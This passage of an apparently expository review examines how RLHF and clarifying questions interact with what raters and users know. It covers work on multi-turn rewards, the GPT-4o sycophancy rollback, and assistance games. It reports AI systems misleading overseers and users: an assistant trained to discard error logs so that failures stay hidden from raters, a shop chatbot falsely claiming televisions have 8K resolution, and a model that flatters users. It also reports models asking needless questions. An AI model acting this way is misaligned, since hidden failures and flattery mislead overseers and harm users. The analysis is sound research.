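where $R^*$ judges the whole conversation. It adds up how well the final result meets the goal and how engaging a language-model judge finds the exchange, then subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the average, Wu and colleagues let the policy continue the conversation with a simulated user for a few turns, usually two. They need no separately trained reward model for this. When they score fresh conversations during training, the policy's current skill at using answers is already part of the score.

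One of their cases shows the effect on a single pair of replies. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gives the code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user had not asked for. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. A language-model judge rated A as more helpful. Both replies scored zero when judged only on whether the code worked, since A's code was wrong and B contained none. B scored clearly higher when the score took into account the next two or three turns. This is direct evidence that a single-turn judge can rank a question too low, but it is one example and the judge was not a person.

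Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these scores. With simulated users, the version trained on fresh conversations solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the original model instructed to ask questions. The trained model also asked questions on a reading-comprehension test that was not part of its training. It asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, while GPT-4o did so on about 15%. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, against 96% for GPT-4o, so much of the gain came with unnecessary questions.

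The study also included 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original Llama, and people finished 10.4% sooner. The third assistant, which was instructed to ask questions, worked less well. One person complained that it had asked "the same questions over and over", and people took longer with it than with the original model. The trained model's advantage may not come from its questions alone, because the training also rewarded engaging conversation.

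### The price of an extra turn

F1 ignores the user's time, and *CollabLLM* fixes its price in advance. But a user who is driving and one who is at a desk would put different prices on a question or a long answer. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, make the price an input. The policy reads two numbers along with the request and tries to maximise

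$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the final answer}).$$

The policy should ask a question when the expected gain in accuracy from asking, $\delta$, is greater than $\alpha$. This is the rule from the painkiller example, with accuracy in place of utility.

The policy was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters that could answer one reading of a request, answer several, or ask a question first. To train it, Berant and colleagues generated many conversations with a simulated user for each request and each pair of penalties. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all readings of the request, then trained the policy on the best conversations that followed that sequence. The table gives the average reward on two datasets, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 100.

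| | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always answers | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Untrained, always asks first | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained policy | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| How often the trained policy asks | 40% | 26% | 43% | 21% |

The penalty for asking a clarifying question was 0, 2 or 20 points, about 7 on average. On ambiguous questions in PACIFIC, a dataset about financial reports, always asking raised accuracy by 10 points, which is more than the average penalty. On AmbigQA it raised accuracy by only 2 points, which is less. Zhang and colleagues' best system had gained 12.5 points on ambiguous AmbigQA questions. The two studies filtered and scored the dataset differently, but part of the gap is probably because Zhang and colleagues' models had been trained to ask questions and use the answers,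 while the Gemma model in this comparison had not.

PACIFIC also gives cleaner evidence that clarifying questions help by resolving ambiguity. The simulated user had no access to the report, so it could not hint at the answer. When the untrained model always asked a clarifying question, its accuracy rose from 52% to 63% on ambiguous questions and fell from 72% to 69% on clear ones.

Before training, the model either ignored the stated penalties or, on AmbigQA, asked more often as the penalty for a question rose. After training, it asked less as the penalty rose, including at values it had not seen in training. The users were simulated and the penalties invented, and Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer how much a turn burdens a real person.

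### Covering several readings at once

Often the best alternative to a question is a reply that covers every case. In the painkiller example, the system could give the standard dose and add that people with the illness should take less. A user who knows whether they are ill then gets the right dose in one turn. This reply is worth 0.8 minus a penalty for the extra sentence the user has to read, so it beats C if the penalty is less than 0.2, even when $q$ is 1. It also suits a general ranker, because its value doesn't depend on what the policy does next.

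This is the strongest argument against making chat systems ask more, and it applies to many everyday requests with two or three likely readings. It works less well when there are many readings, when each would need its own essay or program, or when the user is listening instead of reading. In the experiments by Berant and colleagues, a policy that always covered several readings did far worse than one that always answered directly, with a reward of −46 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions. But that result depends heavily on the penalty for each word. At the highest setting, four extra words lowered the reward as much as the most heavily penalized question did, and few readers would agree with that weighting. The trained policy, which had access to the penalty, covered several readings in 18% of those conversations.

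### How often models ask

The clearest measurement of how often models ask for clarification by default comes from models that are now old. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the same models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards direct answers, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the set-up called for an answer.

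A low rate of clarifying questions isn't necessarily a fault either. AmbigQA counts the question of when the first Soviet atomic test took place as ambiguous because it accepts "7:00 a.m." as well as the date, but hardly anyone would want to be asked which they meant. Rates on people's own requests are more informative. When volunteers brought their own health questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sayres and colleagues found a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies.

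Newer models do ask questions when they can, but some ask too many and others too few. *LHAW* (2026) studied agents that could question a simulated user during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. The agents also performed worse than they had with complete instructions, although the simulated user could supply everything that was missing. Poor questions may be part of the reason. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini did tend to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. Without the option of asking, it had been right on 71% of the items it later asked about, compared with 91% of all items.

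A policy can ask often without asking useful questions. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) reports that about two thirds of single clarifying questions in a search task drew no usable information. Questions about the user's region were a common failure, and the simulated user had nothing to say in at least three quarters of these cases. A real person might have given some answer, so the true failure rate is probably lower. In programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. A model trained to ask only for relevant facts that the user could supply matched GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that another trained system asked on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other systems asked about as often but judged much less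 accurately. Developers can therefore train a policy to ask better questions, but a ranker that simply gave questions a bonus would not achieve this.

### Whether users welcome questions

People seem to mind questions less than the case against asking suggests, at least when they have a stake in the answer. In the first of the health studies by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten people preferred a system that spent several turns asking about their symptoms to one that answered immediately. One said it was like talking to a doctor. In a later study, a different version of the system put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one person in ten answered any. Several hadn't noticed the questions or had thought they were rhetorical.

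The final version showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another. In the painkiller case, this would mean giving the cautious dose while asking about the illness, so that a user who ignored the question would still be safe. In a blinded trial, 130 people used this system and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash for their own health questions. They judged the first system more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which one they would use next time. The two-column layout may account for part of the difference, since the ordinary model didn't have it.

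Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan they received followed their answers. Two of each person's three plans broke a stated requirement, for example by having a lock arrive after its installation deadline.

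Only 17% of those who answered questions found it an effort. On a seven-point scale, they were more satisfied than the group without questions (5.3 against 4.9) and felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9). They also spent less time reading each plan (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty plans unchanged (52% against 39%). Acceptance of correct plans rose by about as much, from 61% to 76%, so people had become more likely to accept any plan but barely better or worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Some of this is reasonable, because the plans did suit them better. But they were most likely to miss an error in the part of the plan that a question had been about, accepting 60% of plans with an error there and 43% of plans with an error elsewhere.

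This adds a risk that the painkiller calculation left out. If the policy asks about the illness and then gives the wrong dose, a user who feels understood may be less likely to notice, so the policy needs to be more reliable before asking is worthwhile. It also complicates the remedy for single-turn comparisons, where raters see only the next turn and tend to score a question too low. Users who rate the whole conversation by how satisfied they feel may score it too high.

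## What raters and users do not know themselves

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer, and ratings help only if raters know enough to judge. A rater judging replies to a stranger's request does not know the stranger's situation and cannot ask about it. Neither the rater nor the user has yet seen what the reply will lead to. Users also may not know what kind of help they prefer until they try it. Developers usually try to improve a ranker by hiring more raters, writing better instructions or training a larger reward model, but these steps help with some of these gaps much more than with others.

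### When the rater does not know the user's situation

Suppose that paid raters compare the two painkiller replies. They don't know whether the user has the illness, so they must go by how likely they think it is. Let $b(z \mid x)$ be the probability that raters give to context $z$ after reading request $x$. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with average utility under this belief as the score, the reward model learns the difference

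$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = \sum_z b(z \mid x)\,\big(u(z, A) - u(z, B)\big).$$

Raters who think that 20% of users are ill put the advantage of the standard dose at −1.2 and choose the cautious reply about 77% of the time. Their ranking is better than the one the users' own votes produced, and the opposite of it, because each user voted for the dose that suited them, while a rater who doesn't know who is asking has to weigh a serious harm against a small inconvenience. But raters who think that only 5% of users are ill put the advantage at 0.45 and choose the standard dose about 61% of the time.

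Hiring more raters who share this mistaken belief only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. A developer who knows that a fifth of users have the illness can help by telling the raters so, but can't tell them whether this particular user has it. A larger reward model predicts the raters' choices more accurately, including those based on a wrong assumption. It may detect a clue in the request that the raters missed, but training does little to make it use the clue, since the raters chose as if it weren't there.

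### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater may also not know what the system did. Chat systems now search the web and run programs, and the person who judges the result often sees little of this work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $s$ be the full record of events, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which record $s'$ lies behind what they saw. If they choose by average value under that belief, ordinary training recovers

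$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

which measures how good the events look to the rater. In the painkiller case, the policy knows no more about the user than the rater does. Here the policy has the full record, so training can teach it to take advantage of what the rater can't see.

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The drivers alone are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant discards the error message. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the rater finds these equally likely and half of all attempts succeed.

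| | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth −5 in total, but the rater values it at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A failure that the rater can see is worth −4, so training teaches the assistant to discard errors unless the rater is more than five-sixths certain that a silent log means a hidden failure.

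Telling raters to be suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose that attempts succeed only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater suspects a cover-up and values stopping at −4.4. Training therefore teaches the assistant to avoid suspicion by attempting the installation openly, even though this is worth −2.5 on average.

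Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, without any randomness, then a policy that training wrongly prefers to the best one must show at least one of these faults. The idea behind the result is simple. For any policy, let $J$ be its true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its value as it looks to the rater, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates. Then

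$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The wrongly preferred policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

Even unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to correct this. In the example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to discard errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only their average value. If the true value of each is 10, the rater makes the same choices as if the open method were worth −10 and the secretive one 30. A reward model that learned the second pair of values would encourage hiding errors. A larger reward model couldn't distinguish the two pairs either, because both lead to the same choices.

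Lang and colleagues also tried a version of RLHF that takes the rater's beliefs into account. In four settings with synthetic raters, ordinary RLHF always chose the wrong action. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It still discarded errors in the setting shown in the table. All of this concerns tiny invented tasks and a single rater with fixed preferences, so it shows how the failure arises but not how common it is. The most dependable remedy is to show raters more of what happened.

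### Judging before and after the outcome

A rater who knew the user's whole situation would still have to predict what the user will do with a reply and how it will turn out. The reply can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the value that a user expects immediately after a conversation with the value judged in hindsight. If $U(s)$ is the utility that follows from state of affairs $s$, the two are

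$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b_y$ is what the user believes after reading reply $y$, and $P$ describes the facts without relying on anything the reply claims. A policy can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the user too hopeful. It can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by leading the user to a better decision.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to collect data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the outcome before the rater gives a judgement. The simulation may be wrong, but the policy gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulator doesn't read the policy's reply.

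Their main test is set in an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and either buys one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer can't. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who overpays gets less than 1.

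In the simulated part of the study, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons collected this way. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase is worth less than −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With training on hindsight ratings, average satisfaction was 0.41 and average utility was 0.18.

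Liang and colleagues then ran a separate study in which 200 people shopped with one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers had trained one version on simulated immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight ratings. Participants gave a first rating after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return their purchase.

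| | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so surveying more people then would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading them. Adding raters averages out mistakes that differ from person to person, but here everyone read the same false claim. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome had no significant correlation with utility.

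This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but hindsight was easier to get in the study than it usually is. The missing fact was in the product table, and a rater with the table could have caught the false claim at once, so the experiment is as much about partial observation as about unknown outcomes. No table shows whether a user should confront their boss or change careers. The human participants also judged only finished chatbots, so no chatbot in the study was trained on real people's hindsight.

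Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes accurate as it extends further, with a remaining error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

when raters compare two policies after $N$ steps. Here $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can be at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but no more than 0.05 after fifty. An assistant that gives relationship advice would need ratings from long after the conversation, and by then many other things have affected the result.

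Hindsight also doesn't solve the voting problem from the painkiller example, because an ill user who has seen the harm still has only one vote.

A larger reward model may contain more information about a reply's likely consequences than the raters have. It would need that information if it were trained to predict outcomes, but not if it is trained to predict immediate ratings, which reflect how pleased people are before they learn the consequences. Better instructions, such as telling raters to check factual claims, help where checking is possible.

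### Immediate approval in a deployed system

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

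The update introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the votes probably made the model even more sycophantic, because such votes can favour agreeable replies. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

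These raters were the users themselves, so they knew their own situations, and there were far more of them than any laboratory could hire, but the problem still occurred. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's admission, made in the first days after the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the votes useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

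The episode is limited evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and published no test that removed only the thumbs signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment. It also published no measurements of what happened to users who followed the model's advice, so the size of any gap between approval and benefit is unknown. The claim that the two diverged rests on the reasonable judgement that flattery and encouragement to act rashly are bad for people.

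The case is mixed evidence on general rankers. OpenAI says that its main reward signal had restrained the model and that a signal taken directly from users helped to undo this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* does acknowledge that, with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". But a chatbot that adapted its personality to each user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have flattered that user more effectively.

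### When people are still learning what they prefer

Seeing the outcome helps users who already know what they want from it, but sometimes users don't know. A student may not know whether summaries or practice problems help them more until they have worked with both for a while. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, called arms, and learns their average rewards by trial. The player tries to keep regret low, which is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. In the assistive version, a person suggests an arm in each round, and a robot decides which arm to pull. Only the person sees the resulting reward, so the robot has to learn from the suggestions alone.

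If the person already knows the arms and usually suggests the best one, helping is easy. The robot can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Suppose that there are two arms and that the person suggests the better one independently 80% of the time. Chan and colleagues show that the expected regret, however long the game lasts, is at most

$$\frac{\mu^* - \mu}{\big(\sqrt{0.8} - \sqrt{0.2}\big)^2} = 5\,(\mu^* - \mu),$$

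where $\mu^*$ and $\mu$ are the average rewards of the better and the worse arm. The robot loses no more than it would by pulling the wrong arm five times. Ordinary reward learning depends on a similar assumption, that people's choices are noisy signs of preferences they already have.

The same robot can fail badly when the person is still learning what they prefer. Suppose a summary is always worth 0.5 to a student, while a set of practice problems is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so practice is better on average. If the first practice set is worth 0, a student who always asks for what has worked best so far will go back to summaries. An assistant that treats these requests as a settled preference can keep giving summaries forever, at an average loss of 0.2 each time. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck this way, with an average loss that never falls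 to zero.

A robot that allows for the person's learning can avoid this. It retries every option occasionally, less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent suggestion. As long as the person most often suggests the option with the best record so far, the average regret falls to zero. The tutor would occasionally offer practice problems again even though the student hadn't asked for them. The robot in the model overrides the person's request, but in a chat system, an offer the user can refuse seems better.

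People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure does poorly alone because they leave the best option whenever it fails. But if they suggest options to a robot and rewards are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer exactly what the last reward was from each suggestion. It can then choose as well as if it had seen all the rewards.

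Chan and colleagues checked these results in simulations with four arms, 50 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. They trained a separate robot for each kind of simulated person, and another robot on the assumption that the person already knows the best arm. The table shows how much total reward each robot added compared with the person acting alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right model of the person | Robot that assumes the person knows the best arm |
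|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to the chance that an option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Helping people on the wrong assumption that they know what they want was worse than not helping them in four cases out of five. Even help based on the right model slightly harmed the nearly optimal learner, who needed no help, because the training method was only approximate.

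The theory also sets a minimum on how much a person has to communicate. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most $f$, the person's suggestions must contain at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,000 possible styles of reply and an error rate of 10%, that is about 8 bits. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so the user would have to make at least eight choices, and more if they made some before they knew what they liked.

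More raters help with this gap only to the extent that tastes are shared. If most students who have worked with both methods come to prefer practice problems, the assistant has a good reason to suggest them to a newcomer. Choices by thousands of people who have tried neither are much weaker evidence. A developer could ask people to use both kinds of help for a week before comparing them, since they can't learn what they will like from instructions. A larger reward model fitted to single comparisons still treats a student's first choice and fiftieth as equally good evidence. To do better, it would need data on the order of the choices and what the student had tried in between.

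Turning the idea into a method for chat systems is much harder. The simulated people follow simple rules, the options never change, and the robots trained on huge numbers of simulated games with access to the true rewards. None of this shows how to tell a user who is still exploring from one who has decided. Little research has built directly on the model. One exception, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), lets the robot observe the class of reward each pull gives, so it only has to learn how the person values a few kinds of result rather than every arm. Meanwhile, RLHF became standard in a form that doesn't account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The claim that has lasted best is the modest one that a system can do harm by treating early choices as settled preferences.

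### Helping people to judge

Defenders of RLHF have a good reply to much of this. They say the method teaches a policy whatever people reward, so the main task is getting people to reward the right thing, and critics underestimate how much effort goes into that. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, contractors worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. The model also cited sources, so they could check its claims. Such assistance could improve as models do, so it is more promising than asking people to try harder.

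The reply is strongest when a model can look up the missing fact. A model could read thousands of log lines and point out the discarded error, or compare the shop chatbot's claims with the product table. The sycophancy case also supports favouring careful judgement over sheer numbers, since a few experienced testers noticed something that did not show up in the users' votes or OpenAI's automated tests.

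Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the policy about what it did, but a policy that is rewarded for hiding a failure may also be rewarded for denying it. Getting a model to report the information it has in terms a person can understand remains an open problem. A separate checker is safer if it has its own access to the records.

The hindsight experiments are a form of assisted rating, because the rater sees a model's simulation of the likely outcome. They suggest that the simulator needn't be very strong. Average utility after training was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 served as its own simulator, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model did and −0.71 with immediate ratings. But a language model gave the ratings in that comparison, so the results don't show how human raters would use such help.

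No amount of assistance can supply a fact that only the user has. Let $a$ be the advice that a helper gives the rater. If the helper works only from general knowledge, the request, and replies that the policy wrote from that request, then

$$I(z; a) \le I(z; x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that the advice can't reveal more about the user's context than the request already does. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4's guesses at what Chatbot Arena users cared about barely improved a reward model's predictions.

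In the painkiller case, a helper could still improve a rater's judgment by pointing out that the standard dose is dangerous for people with the illness and that about a fifth of users have it. A rater who had been thinking of healthy users would then prefer the cautious dose. But even the best-informed rater would have to put the chance that this user is ill at about 20%.

If a user rated replies to their own requests with a model's help, the user could supply the fact that they are ill, and the model could explain that this makes the standard dose dangerous. This seems the most promising use of assisted rating for personal questions, provided that the model doesn't flatter the user as well. Assisted rating isn't enough for the student who hasn't yet tried practice problems, because neither the student nor the model knows yet how trying them would turn out. Somebody has to suggest trying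 them, and that suggestion can come from the policy but not from someone who only rates finished replies.

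## Whether learning what people want can be separated from helping them

Some researchers conclude that a system should learn what a person wants while helping them, rather than in a separate step beforehand, because only the policy can ask questions and make suggestions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) makes this case. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, later explained it on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

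The argument is that an assistant starts out without knowing exactly what the person wants, and some of the missing information arrives only during the task. What the assistant should do now can depend on information it will get later. A system that finishes learning before it acts cannot plan for that later information, so a system that combines learning and acting can do at least as well, and sometimes better.

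All of this concerns agents that make the best possible decisions. Shah says the paper is about whether such agents would do what people want, not how to build them.

### Reward learning as a special case

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a standard definition. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the person takes action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes action $a^R_t$. Both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. They try to maximise

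$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The person knows $\theta$, so their policy $\pi_H$ can depend on it. The assistant starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$, and its policy $\pi_R$ depends on what has happened so far. In a chat, the actions are messages, and $\theta$ includes hidden context, such as whether the user has the illness in the painkiller example. Asking a question is also an action. Knowing $\theta$ has no value by itself, so the assistant asks only if the answer should lead to better actions later.

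In reward learning, one process interacts with the person and estimates $\theta$, and a separate process acts on the estimate. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an extreme version that people discussed before large language models, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. The estimate can be a full probability distribution over what the person might want, so the argument doesn't depend on reward learning being overconfident.

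Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. All communication must come before all action, and the person's actions may only convey information. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which builds on their work, defines the second restriction to mean that the person's actions do not affect how the world changes.

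The reason for the equivalence is short. Let $h$ be the record of the communication phase. After it, the assistant learns nothing more about $\theta$, so the course of events depends on its plan but not on $\theta$. Leaving out the discount factor, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\,\Big|\,h\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar R_h(s_t, a_t)\,\Big|\,h\Big], \qquad \bar R_h(s, a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h)\, R(s, a; \theta).$$

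The best plan is therefore the one that does best under a single average reward function, and that function is all the planner needs from the learning process. If the person can still speak or act after $h$, later events depend on $\theta$, and the average is no longer enough. The earlier defence of averaging for a leaflet writer also depended on the writer being unable to question the readers.

### The pie example

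Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each hour she waits subtracts 0.2. The crust takes an hour to make, filling and baking the pie takes another, and Alice will be home in two hours.

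| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Alice's wait | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and finish the pie | 1/3 | None | 0.33 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 1 | 2 hours | 0.6 |
| Make the crust, wait for Alice, ask, then finish | 1 | 1 hour | 0.8 |

A robot that may ask only in the first phase can guess the filling or put off all the work until Alice is home. It cannot make the crust before it asks, because it may act on the world only after the asking phase ends. The best plan also includes the step "put in whichever filling Alice names", which depends on an answer the robot doesn't have yet. A separate acting process cannot include that step, because it gets no more answers after it receives its estimate.

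Shah says that alternating between the two processes, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve this. While Alice is out, the acting process still plans as if its present estimate were final, so it makes the crust and then guesses which filling to use. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a more general case, in which the assistant knows that it will learn the true reward after some delay and can't learn more before then. The best behaviour balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. Making only the crust does this, because all three pies remain possible.

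In the table, asking at all raises the value from 0.33 to 0.6, and doing some of the work before asking, which requires combining the processes, adds another 0.2. If Alice could answer the phone, the robot could ask first and have the right pie ready when she got home, so separating the processes would not lower the value. This part of the argument matters little in a short chat, because the user is usually there to answer a question straight away. It matters more for an agent that works for hours while the user is away, since the agent has to decide what it can safely do before the user comes back.

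### Relevant questions and learning from behaviour

According to the argument, combining learning with action has two further benefits. One is that the assistant asks only relevant questions. Shah imagines a household robot that sensibly asks when its owner likes to eat, but then asks what colour they would paint the house and where they would hide if aliens invaded. All the answers give information about $\theta$, but judging which are useful requires predicting what the robot will do, and in reward learning only the acting process makes that prediction.

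For example, suppose the owner is equally likely to name any of eight house colours, and equally likely to want dinner at six or seven. The answer about paint carries 3 bits of information and the one about dinner carries 1, so a process that only tries to reduce its uncertainty about $\theta$ would ask about paint. An assistant in an assistance game values a question only by how much the answer should improve what it does next. That value is zero when the same action is best whatever the answer, so the question about paint is worthless unless someone is about to paint the house.

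A defender of reward learning can reply that developers could supply the learning process with information about the expected tasks. In a chat, the user's request already provides much of this information, and few systems would respond to a question about painkillers by asking about house paint. Choosing among questions that all concern the topic is harder, and a forecast of the possible replies is still useful for that choice.

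The other benefit is that the assistant can learn from what the person does during the task, without asking anything. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch the person bake one whole pie and help with the next, but it couldn't use what it saw to help with the first. Similarly, if a user in a chat responds to a long answer with "shorter, please", the assistant should use that in its next message.

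### From the argument to reward models for chat

In RLHF, developers use comparisons to estimate what people want, then train a policy to act on the estimate. This makes RLHF look like a clear case of reward learning, but the trained policy can also read the user's latest message and adjust its behavior, which its reward model can't do. When a user asks for a shorter answer, an ordinary chat system writes one without any update to the reward model.

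Shah himself distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and his argument is about what it does. He says that developers can use human feedback to train either a system that acts as an assistant in his sense or one that first estimates a reward and then maximises it. So his argument doesn't show that training with a reward model is a mistake.

"What people want" can mean either a general standard for judging how well a system served a person in a given situation, or the facts about one particular person. Developers can learn the standard in advance, but they have to leave the facts about the person undecided until the conversation.

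To see how this would work, let $\tau$ be a whole conversation, including the user's messages, and let $r(z, \tau)$ be a learned score for how well it served a user in context $z$. This is a context-conditioned reward model applied to conversations. Developers could train it separately and then train a policy to maximise

$$\sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(z, \tau)\big],$$

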